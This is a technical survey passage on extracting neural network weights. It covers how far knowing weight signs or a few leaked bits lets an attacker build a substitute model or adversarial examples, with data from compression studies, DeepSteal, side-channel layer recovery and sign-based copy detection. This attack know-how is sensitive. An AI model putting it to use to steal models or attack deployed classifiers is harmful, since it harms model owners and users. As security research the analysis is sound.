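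In the bell-curve calculation, setting the smallest 46% of the weights to zero and giving the rest the same size also helps, cutting the squared error from 36% to 19%. An attacker who knows only the signs can't do this, because signs don't show which weights are small. But an attacker who measures signs through noisy answers may learn this without extra queries, since the weights whose signs remain unclear after many queries are probably small.

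The same team tested DistilBERT, a language model with about 65 million parameters, on finding names in text. They reduced six of its layers to signs, one at a time, and kept the exact weights in the others. The model failed almost completely when an early layer was reduced, but kept nearly all its performance when one of the last layers was. An error in an early layer passes through every layer after it, as in the simplified calculation above. Because only one layer was reduced at a time, the test doesn't show how well the model would work with signs alone.

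### Signs are the part that doesn't compress

If weight signs followed a pattern, an attacker could learn some of them and work out the rest. In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) looked for patterns in two image classifiers and in TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. They split each weight matrix into a matrix of signs and a matrix of sizes, then tried to rebuild each from a few independent columns. This worked much better for the sizes than for the signs. The singular values of the sign matrices closely matched those of matrices whose signs were chosen at random with equal probability.

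They also counted how often each of the 512 possible sign patterns occurred in three-by-three blocks of neighbouring weights. If some patterns had been much more common than others, each sign would have held less than one bit of information. The estimate was close to one bit for all three networks. Blocks this small would miss patterns linking distant weights, although the column test should detect some of those.

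The signs look random because most of them are left over from the random weights that training starts with. Training changes weights in tiny steps, so a weight can change sign only by passing close to zero, and most never do. Sakai and Ichikawa followed 200,000 weights of Pythia-1B, a language model trained on 300 billion tokens. They counted a sign change only when a weight moved from clearly positive to clearly negative or back, to leave out weights that hover around zero.

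| Changes of sign | Share of weights |
|---|---|
| None | 84.0% |
| One | 12.7% |
| Two | 2.6% |
| Three or more | 0.7% |

About 13% of the weights made an odd number of changes and so ended up with the opposite sign.

Repeated changes are rare for a reason that Sakai and Ichikawa turn into a theorem. After changing sign, a weight has to move away from zero and then come all the way back before it can change again. If the chance of coming back is never more than g, and the chance of getting close to zero in the first place is h, then the chance of at least k changes is at most

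h × g^(k−1),

plus a small allowance for unusually large training steps. The Pythia figures fit this shape well. About 16% of the weights changed sign at least once, and about 21% of those changed again.

Sakai and Ichikawa also compared networks with 31 million to 12.9 billion parameters and report that signs change less often in larger models. They trained each network for only 1,000 steps, so this is weak evidence about fully trained models. In ResNet-20, only 9% of the signs changed between steps 500 and 2,000, but Frankle and colleagues concluded from their mixing experiment that even these few changes were important.

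For an attacker making a rough copy, the signs are therefore harder to get than the sizes. The sizes have structure that could help fill in missing values, but each missing sign is close to a coin toss, so learning it takes about one bit of information. It would take less if the attacker knew the random starting weights, for example because the owner had published the program and the random seed. If 13% of the signs had flipped since the start and the attacker didn't know which ones, learning each sign would take only about 0.57 bits.

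Owners could also make their networks' signs predictable. To save storage, Sakai and Ichikawa train networks from scratch on a simple sign pattern that a short recipe can regenerate, and keep the weights away from zero so that the pattern survives. In a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons, 4,096 numbers determine all 1,048,576 signs. This hardly affected the quality of a language model with 512 million parameters, and it helped under heavy compression. At one bit per weight, a ResNet trained this way had the right answer among its top five predictions for 42% of ImageNet photographs, while an ordinary one compressed by the same technique did so for 0.5%, the same as random guessing. But anyone who obtained the recipe would have nearly all the signs without sending a query.

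### Language models at one bit per weight

Large language models are where compression to one bit has attracted the most work, and they show how far plain signs fall short. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the model is hesitating between at each step. Lower is better. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *All for 1-Bit*, compared their own method, AF1, with plain rounding and with four earlier methods, BiLLM, STBLLM, ARB-LLM and HBLLM. These are their results for LLaMA-3-8B, with the average accuracy on seven language tasks:

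| Method | Bits per weight | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16 | 6.14 | 72.5% |
| Plain one-bit rounding | 1.00 | 2.57 million | 25.8% |
| STBLLM | 3.50 | 196 | 29.4% |
| BiLLM | 2.88 | 48.2 | 35.4% |
| ARB-LLM | 2.51 | 29.0 | 46.2% |
| HBLLM | 3.25 | 14.3 | 55.4% |
| AF1 | 1.00 | 22.2 | 45.5% |
| AF1 | 2.50 | 8.07 | 67.4% |

Plain rounding destroys the model's ability to predict text. LLaMA-3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a program that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The rounded model's perplexity is 20 times that, because it gives high probability to the wrong tokens. Its accuracy is about the same as guessing.

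The four earlier methods do better partly because they store more than signs. For instance, they keep scales for small groups of weights, or mark the most important weights and store those more precisely. Their developers often describe the result as one-bit, but Zhao and colleagues count 2.5 to 3.5 bits per weight in total. *HBLLM* (2025) reports perplexities of 1.22 to 2.48 times the original and 74% to 89% of the original accuracy on question answering. The figures in the table fall within both ranges, so the two papers differ on the number of bits but not on performance.

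A newer method, *LBLLM* (2026), stores one bit for each weight and a second bit that assigns the weight to a group. If each group has its own scale, every weight can take four values. For weights with a bell-shaped distribution, this could reduce the squared error from 36% to as little as 12%.

AF1 uses at most one bit per weight for the weights it compresses, but the whole model averages more. The file for an instruction-tuned version of the 8B model is 1.56 gigabytes, or about 1.55 bits per parameter, because some parts remain at higher precision.

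However, AF1 replaces each weight matrix with the product of two smaller sign matrices, plus some scales, so the bits it stores are not the signs of the original weights. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights. Two sign matrices of 4,096 by 2,048 and 2,048 by 4,096 have the same total number of entries, but each entry of their product is a sum of 2,048 terms and can take many values. Coding weights together like this can be more accurate than storing one sign per weight. For bell-shaped weights, the theoretical minimum error is 25% of the weights' squared size, compared with 36% when storing one sign per weight. But computing the two matrices requires the full weights, so an attacker who has learned only the original signs can't build them.

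AF1 also relies on 128 passages of text, which it runs through the original model to find out which inputs and outputs matter most. It gives sensitive layers more of the available bits. At the end, it freezes the signs and tunes only the scales to match the compressed model's predictions to the original's as closely as possible. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, this last step reduced perplexity from 41.3 to 30.5. An attacker could imitate only this step through queries, because it needs the original's predictions but not its weights.

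Retraining the whole network gives slightly better results but takes much longer. On LLaMA-2-7B, AF1 took 5.9 hours on one graphics processor and reached a perplexity of 11.2. LittleBit and OneBit, which retrain the model with one-bit weights, reached somewhat lower perplexities but took about 40 and 228 times as long, respectively.

Larger models lose less accuracy. Guessing would score about 25% on the seven tasks. At one bit per weight, LLaMA-3-8B keeps 43% of its lead over guessing, while LLaMA-3-70B keeps 68%. Scores on harder tasks fall more than the averages suggest. The instruction-tuned 8B model solved 83% of school mathematics problems before compression and 45% after. On programming problems, its score fell from 67% to 37%.

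Perplexity can hide such losses. At 2.5 bits, AF1 lowered Gemma-3-12B's perplexity from 25.2 to 15.9, an apparent improvement, but the model's accuracy on the seven tasks fell from 72.2% to 70.4%. The tuning may have fitted the model to the kind of text in the perplexity test. Neither measure shows how often the compressed model gives the same answer as the original, which matters more to an attacker who wants a copy to practise attacks on.

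### When only the changes are unknown

Many companies fine-tune a public model, called the base model, by training it a little further for their own purpose. An attacker who targets such a model already has a good approximation of every weight and lacks only the changes from fine-tuning.

In BitDelta (2024), Liu, Xiao and colleagues showed that one bit per weight can be enough to store these changes. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones and keep the sign of each difference, plus one scale per weight matrix. Suppose fine-tuning moves one weight from 0.0300 to 0.0306 and another from −0.0200 to −0.0197. Both differences are positive, so with a scale of 0.0005, the reconstructed weights are 0.0305 and −0.0195. As in AF1, the method then tunes the scales so that the outputs match those of the fine-tuned model. They found that the compressed models performed close to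 the fine-tuned ones, including models with 70 billion parameters.

Reducing the differences to signs leaves 36% of their squared size as error if they follow a bell curve, the same share as when a whole network is reduced to signs. But the differences are small. If they are typically 2% as large as the weights, the remaining error is about 0.015% of the weights' squared size, about 60 times less than the error from storing the whole network in four bits per weight. The base model supplies everything else at full precision, so there is much less error to build up from layer to layer.

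For a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters and a known base, the attacker therefore has to extract 7 billion bits, which is less than one gigabyte, instead of about 14 gigabytes. A service that returns one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 reveals at most 15 bits per token, so the attacker needs at least 467 million tokens of output if the signs of the changes are as unpredictable as weight signs.

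These bits record whether each weight went up or down in fine-tuning, not whether the weight is positive or negative. In the example, both weights keep the sign they had in the base model, and most weights in a lightly fine-tuned model should do the same. An attacker who extracted every weight sign of such a model would learn almost nothing they couldn't get from the base model. They would need the direction of each weight's change, which none of the query attacks described above can measure in a language model.

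## What attackers gain from partly known weights

Most experiments with partly known weights start from leaks in the hardware that runs a network, not from queries. They show how much partial knowledge helps an attacker who already has it, but not whether queries could supply it. Unlike the owners in the compression experiments, these attackers never see the exact weights, but they can use training to fill in what is missing.

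### Training inside the known intervals

In *DeepSteal*, Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) tested image classifiers that store each weight in 8 bits. Their attacker knows some of these bits and the architecture, and has about 8% of the training images with their correct labels (4,096 for CIFAR-10). The attacker has to train a substitute from this information, without any answers from the original network.

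In the usual format, an 8-bit weight is a whole number from −128 to 127, multiplied by a common scale. The top bit is 1 for negative numbers and 0 for the rest, so it gives the weight sign. Each further bit halves the range of possible values. For example, a weight of 20 is stored as 00010100:

| Known bits | Possible values | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | −128 to 127 | not used |
| 0 | 0 to 127 | 63.5 |
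| 00 | 0 to 63 | 31.5 |
| 000 | 0 to 31 | 15.5 |
| All eight | 20 | 20 |

A bit is useful only if the attacker also knows all the bits above it. An attacker who knows only the last bit can tell whether the weight is even or odd, but its value could still be anywhere in the range. Rakin and colleagues therefore discard any bit if a bit above it is unknown.

The substitute starts with each partly known weight at the midpoint of its interval, each fully known weight at its exact value, and the others at random values. Training then tries to minimize

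classification error + λ × (distance of the partly known weights from their midpoints),

where λ sets how strongly the second term, the penalty, pulls weights towards their midpoints. The fully known weights stay fixed, and the penalty doesn't apply to the unknown ones. After each step, the program moves any weight that has left its interval back inside. If the attacker knows the top two bits of the example and a training step would take the weight from 5 to −4, the program sets it to 0. For the last 40 or so iterations, the program drops both the penalty and the limits and makes only small changes, so some weights may still end up outside their intervals.

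If the attacker knows only top bits, every weight with a known bit starts with the right sign and a size of 63.5, which is too large for most of them. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 on this scale, about 97% are smaller than 63.5 in size, and the best common size would be about 24. The excess size may do little harm in ResNets, which rescale each layer's outputs and so largely cancel a common factor in its weights.

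### What the signs add

Rakin and colleagues measured the substitute's accuracy, its agreement with the original, and its usefulness for making adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them. They worked out the changes on the substitute, then tested the altered images on the original. The lower the original's accuracy on these images, the better the attack worked.

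They trained three substitutes for each setting and reported the averages. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy, ResNet-18 | Agreement, ResNet-18 | Original's accuracy under attack, ResNet-18 | Agreement, VGG-11 | Original's accuracy under attack, VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | 72.7% | 73.6% | 62.6% | 71.5% | 62.1% |
| Top bit of roughly half the weights | 77.0% | 78.2% | 54.8% | 74.0% | 58.3% |
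| Top bit of about 92% of the weights | 88.7% | 90.6% | 2.2% | 80.4% | 26.4% |
| The same, plus many lower bits | 89.2% | 90.6% | 1.9% | 86.6% | 17.2% |
| All weights exactly | 93.2% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 4.6% |

The third row is close to a test with signs alone. These top bits make up only 11.5% of the network's bits, but they close almost two thirds of the gap in agreement on ResNet-18 and nearly all of the gap in adversarial attacks. The lower bits add little on ResNet-18, although they reveal more than half of the weights completely. On ResNet-34, a deeper version, adding them reduced accuracy from 89.4% to 88.0%. They helped more on VGG-11, a much larger classifier with 132 million parameters.

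An attacker who learned the signs of a network's weights one at a time would gain little until they knew nearly all of them. On ResNet-18, learning the first half of the signs raised agreement by less than 5 points, while learning the next 40% raised it by more than 12.

When the attacker knew half the top bits, using the lower bits as well weakened the attack. On VGG-11, the original model's accuracy under attack was then 63.5%, slightly higher than when the attacker knew only the architecture. Rakin and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, which constrains some weights tightly while others remain unknown.

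Agreement and adversarial success don't always improve by similar amounts. On a set of German traffic signs, a substitute trained without any weight bits already agreed with the original on 98.0% of images, because both were nearly always right. Leaked bits raised agreement only to 98.8%, but they reduced the original's accuracy under attack from 68.3% to 43.5%. The task was so easy that different networks gave the same answers without having the same weak points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, leaked bits raised agreement from 34.0% to 64.1% and reduced accuracy under attack from 42.7% to 6.6%.

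The baseline in these comparisons is weak because it uses ordinary training on a small number of images. Rakin and colleagues also list an earlier result by Jagielski and colleagues, who knew none of the weights and used MixMatch, a method for training with few labels. On CIFAR-10, their copy reached 93.9% agreement with the original network, while the substitute with leaked bits reached 91.8% on a network of the same type. So an attacker who only wants to copy predictions may do as well by using a better training method. Leaked bits have a clearer advantage for adversarial examples. Those made on the same substitute reduced the accuracy of the network it copied to 0.16%.

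None of this shows that an attacker could get the signs through queries. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so 92% of its signs amount to roughly 10 million bits if they are as unpredictable as the signs of other trained networks. A label from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, so the attacker would need at least three million labels, and none of the query attacks described so far works on such a network. The attacker could also use three million labels to train an ordinary substitute. Rakin and colleagues' baseline used no answers from the original network, so their results don't show whether recovering the signs would be a better use of queries than training a substitute.

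### Keeping the lower layers and training the rest

An attacker might instead know the first few layers almost exactly and the others not at all. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with simulated leaks. The paper's attacker recovers a network layer by layer, starting at the input, from idealized, noise-free measurements. The networks store and compute in 16-bit floating-point numbers.

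On a classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights, 5,000 measurements produced a copy as accurate as the original, while even 150,000 left some weights wrong. An attacker who accepts approximate weights therefore needs less than a thirtieth of the measurements required to recover the weights exactly. Adversarial examples made on the approximate copy fooled the original about as often as examples made with the exact weights.

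Small errors do little harm here because they tend to disappear. A neuron adds up many products, and once the running total is large, 16-bit rounding removes tiny differences. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the running totals returned to their original values within a few additions. ReLU removes more errors because it sets both the correct and the incorrect total to zero if both are negative. In the query attacks, by contrast, small errors could grow because the attacker had to solve equations that amplified them.

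Wrong signs did much more damage. Because the last layer's inputs are never negative, the attacker can hardly tell from the leak whether an output's weights are correct or have every sign reversed. With 6,000 and 7,000 measurements, the program chose the reversed version for an output, and the copy's accuracy fell sharply. The attacker can correct this by testing the copy on a few labelled images of each class. If it keeps getting one class wrong, the attacker reverses that output's weights and tests again. In deeper networks, the same ambiguity affects hidden layers. The attacker then checks which choice makes it possible to recover the next layer, much as Foerster and colleagues did with doubtful neuron signs.

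Depth was the main obstacle. On a version of VGG-11 with 9.7 million weights, the second layer took 500 measurements, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. ResNet-18 has 21 layers to recover, and with 200,000 measurements the attack still failed in the second-to-last one. The attacker can tell where recovery fails, because the best candidate for each weight no longer stands out from the others.

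For all three architectures, Qaiss and colleagues then kept the layers below that point, reset the rest to random values, and trained the network on CIFAR-10. The more layers the attacker had recovered, the fewer labelled images the copy needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. Adversarial examples made on the copy also fooled the original more often. As the number of retrained layers grew, this advantage shrank until the copy was hardly better than an ordinary substitute.

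The attacker needs fewer labelled images but may not save money. Analysing the 200,000 measurements took about 2,400 hours of GPU computing, which would cost more than $5,000, whereas training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from scratch usually takes a few hours at most on one GPU. Recovering only the first layers would cost less, but the approach makes sense mainly for an attacker who has trouble getting labelled data.

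Realistic noise would prevent most of this. In one test, Qaiss and colleagues simulated 12.24 million measurements of EfficientNet-B0, another trained image classifier, with noise set to match an earlier physical experiment. The attack recovered 33.9% of the first layer's 864 weights exactly, and 1.74% of the second layer's weights.

Query attacks also start at the first layer and tend to fail deeper in the network, so an attacker could complete a partial extraction in the same way. However, Qaiss and colleagues kept weights that were correct in nearly all of their 16 bits. They didn't test the case where the attacker knows only the signs of the weights in the lower layers.

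### Completing a network from directions and labels

Biswas and colleagues came closer to a query attack. They started with the signatures of some neurons, but not the neurons' signs or biases, and used predicted labels to build a complete network. The extraction was assisted, so they didn't obtain the signatures from queries alone.

Their procedure first estimates each recovered neuron's bias from its dual points. It then fits an output layer to the labels and searches for the combination of neuron signs that best matches the labels. Finally, it trains the biases, the output layer and the missing neurons while keeping the directions of the recovered weights fixed.

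The experiments used small networks that classify computer-generated clusters of points, and larger ones trained on CIFAR-10. Half of the networks used leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. The last column of the table gives the agreement of a copy trained on labels alone.

| Network | Signatures recovered | Neuron signs correct | Agreement | Agreement, labels alone |
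|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, 32 hidden neurons, ReLU | 20 | 60% | 99.3% | 96.1% |
| Clusters, 256 hidden neurons, ReLU | 139 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Clusters, 256 hidden neurons, leaky ReLU | 226 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 832 hidden neurons, ReLU | 499 | 53% | 56.4% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 832 hidden neurons, leaky ReLU | 807 | 54% | 58.3% | 52.9% |

In 40 further runs on the two smallest networks, agreement on 5,000 new inputs ranged from 98.9% to 99.9%. But on the cluster networks, using labels alone often worked just as well, so these results are little help in judging the value of the signatures.

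On CIFAR-10, the signatures appear to add five or six percentage points of agreement. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers used the same images to decide when to stop training and to measure agreement. The comparison also leaves out the labels used to find dual points, which numbered between 700,000 and 12 million per run on the cluster networks. A copy trained on that many additional labels might have closed the gap.

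Signatures can be of little use without neuron signs. The researchers had 97% of the signatures of the leaky ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10, but the finished copy still classified more than two in five images differently from the original. Barely half of the neuron signs were right, about as many as guessing would get. The bound that Biswas and colleagues proved on errors in a neuron's direction cannot help here because it doesn't determine the neuron sign.

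### Why high agreement doesn't show that the weights are right

For two of the cluster networks in the table, the copy agreed perfectly with the original even though half of its neuron signs were wrong. In a later test, Biswas and colleagues stopped the sign step from reading the original's weights. Only 46% of the signs it decided were correct, but the finished copies still agreed with the originals on 99.7% of inputs on average.

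Most of this agreement comes from fitting the output layer. For the ReLU network with 256 hidden neurons, this step raised agreement from 14% to 100% before the search for signs began. An output layer can often separate well-spaced clusters even if the hidden neurons compute something different from those in the original network.

For example, the two-neuron network from the first section has A = ReLU(x + 3y − 1), B = ReLU(2x − y) and f = 3A − 2B + 1, and it answers "yes" at (2, 1) and "no" at (10, 1). If an attacker gets A's neuron sign wrong but B right, the copy's A is 0 at both inputs, while its B is 3 at the first and 19 at the second. The attacker can then fit a new output, 10 − B, to the two labels. It gives 7 ("yes") and −9 ("no"), so the copy agrees with the original at both inputs. But at (10, 5) the original gives 72 − 30 + 1 = 43 ("yes"), while the copy gives 10 − 15 = −5 ("no").

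Biswas and colleagues found the same effect when they tested inputs spread more widely than the training data. The leaky ReLU copy with 256 hidden neurons agreed with the original on all the ordinary test inputs but on only 28% of the widely spread ones. A copy trained on labels alone agreed with the original on 37% of the widely spread inputs.

### How much precision each use needs

The uses of a partial copy differ in how precisely the attacker has to know the weights.

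| Use | Knowledge that was enough in a test | Tested with weight signs alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying predictions | None on easy tasks; about 92% of the signs for 91% agreement on CIFAR-10 | Nearly, with training on labelled images |
| Saving training data | Lower layers at close to 16 bits per weight; signs also raise accuracy for a fixed number of images | Nearly, in the same experiment |
| Making adversarial examples | About 92% of the signs for ResNets; more bits helped on VGG-11 | Nearly, in the same experiment |
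| Proving that a model was copied | Not tested | No |

The qualifier "nearly" is needed because Rakin and colleagues' attacker lacked about 8% of the signs and used 4,096 labelled images to learn suitable sizes for the weights. Without further training, a network reduced to its signs does much worse on all but easy tasks, as the compression experiments showed.

A copy that has to match the original closely without training needs more bits. In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) consider a weight's sign, its exponent (which gives the nearest power of two below its size) and the first seven bits of its mantissa enough. These 16 bits leave an error of less than 1% per weight. In their example, a weight of about −0.2088 was recovered as about −0.2080, ignoring a factor common to the whole neuron.

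Making adversarial examples probably takes less precision than copying the network exactly, because the attacker only has to find an input change that fools both the substitute and the original. Knowing most of the signs seems to give the substitute similar weak points to the original's, even where the sizes of the weights differ. This is a plausible reading of Rakin and colleagues' results, but they didn't compare the weak points directly.

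Proving that someone copied a model is a different task, because the person looking for evidence is usually the owner, who already knows one set of weights. High agreement between two models' predictions is poor evidence of copying, since a network trained without access to the original's weights agreed with it on 98% of the traffic sign images.

Weight signs could be better evidence, and the owner might need only a few hundred. Suppose the owner recovers 200 signs from a suspected copy, and 150 match the original. If each sign in an unrelated network has an independent 50% chance of matching, the chance of at least 150 matches is less than one in a trillion. In practice, the owner would have to allow for the neurons being in a different order, and neighbouring weights in a first layer may not be independent. Known query methods for ReLU networks would reveal the ratios of the weights as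 well as their signs, and matching ratios would be stronger evidence than matching signs alone.

Such a test could also miss copies and flag innocent developers. A thief who trained a new network on the original's outputs would have different weights, and the signs would match only by chance. Two honest developers, however, might start from the same published random weights. If training independently reversed 13% of the signs in each network, the share that Sakai and Ichikawa's counts imply for Pythia-1B, about 77% of the signs would match even though neither developer had copied the other.
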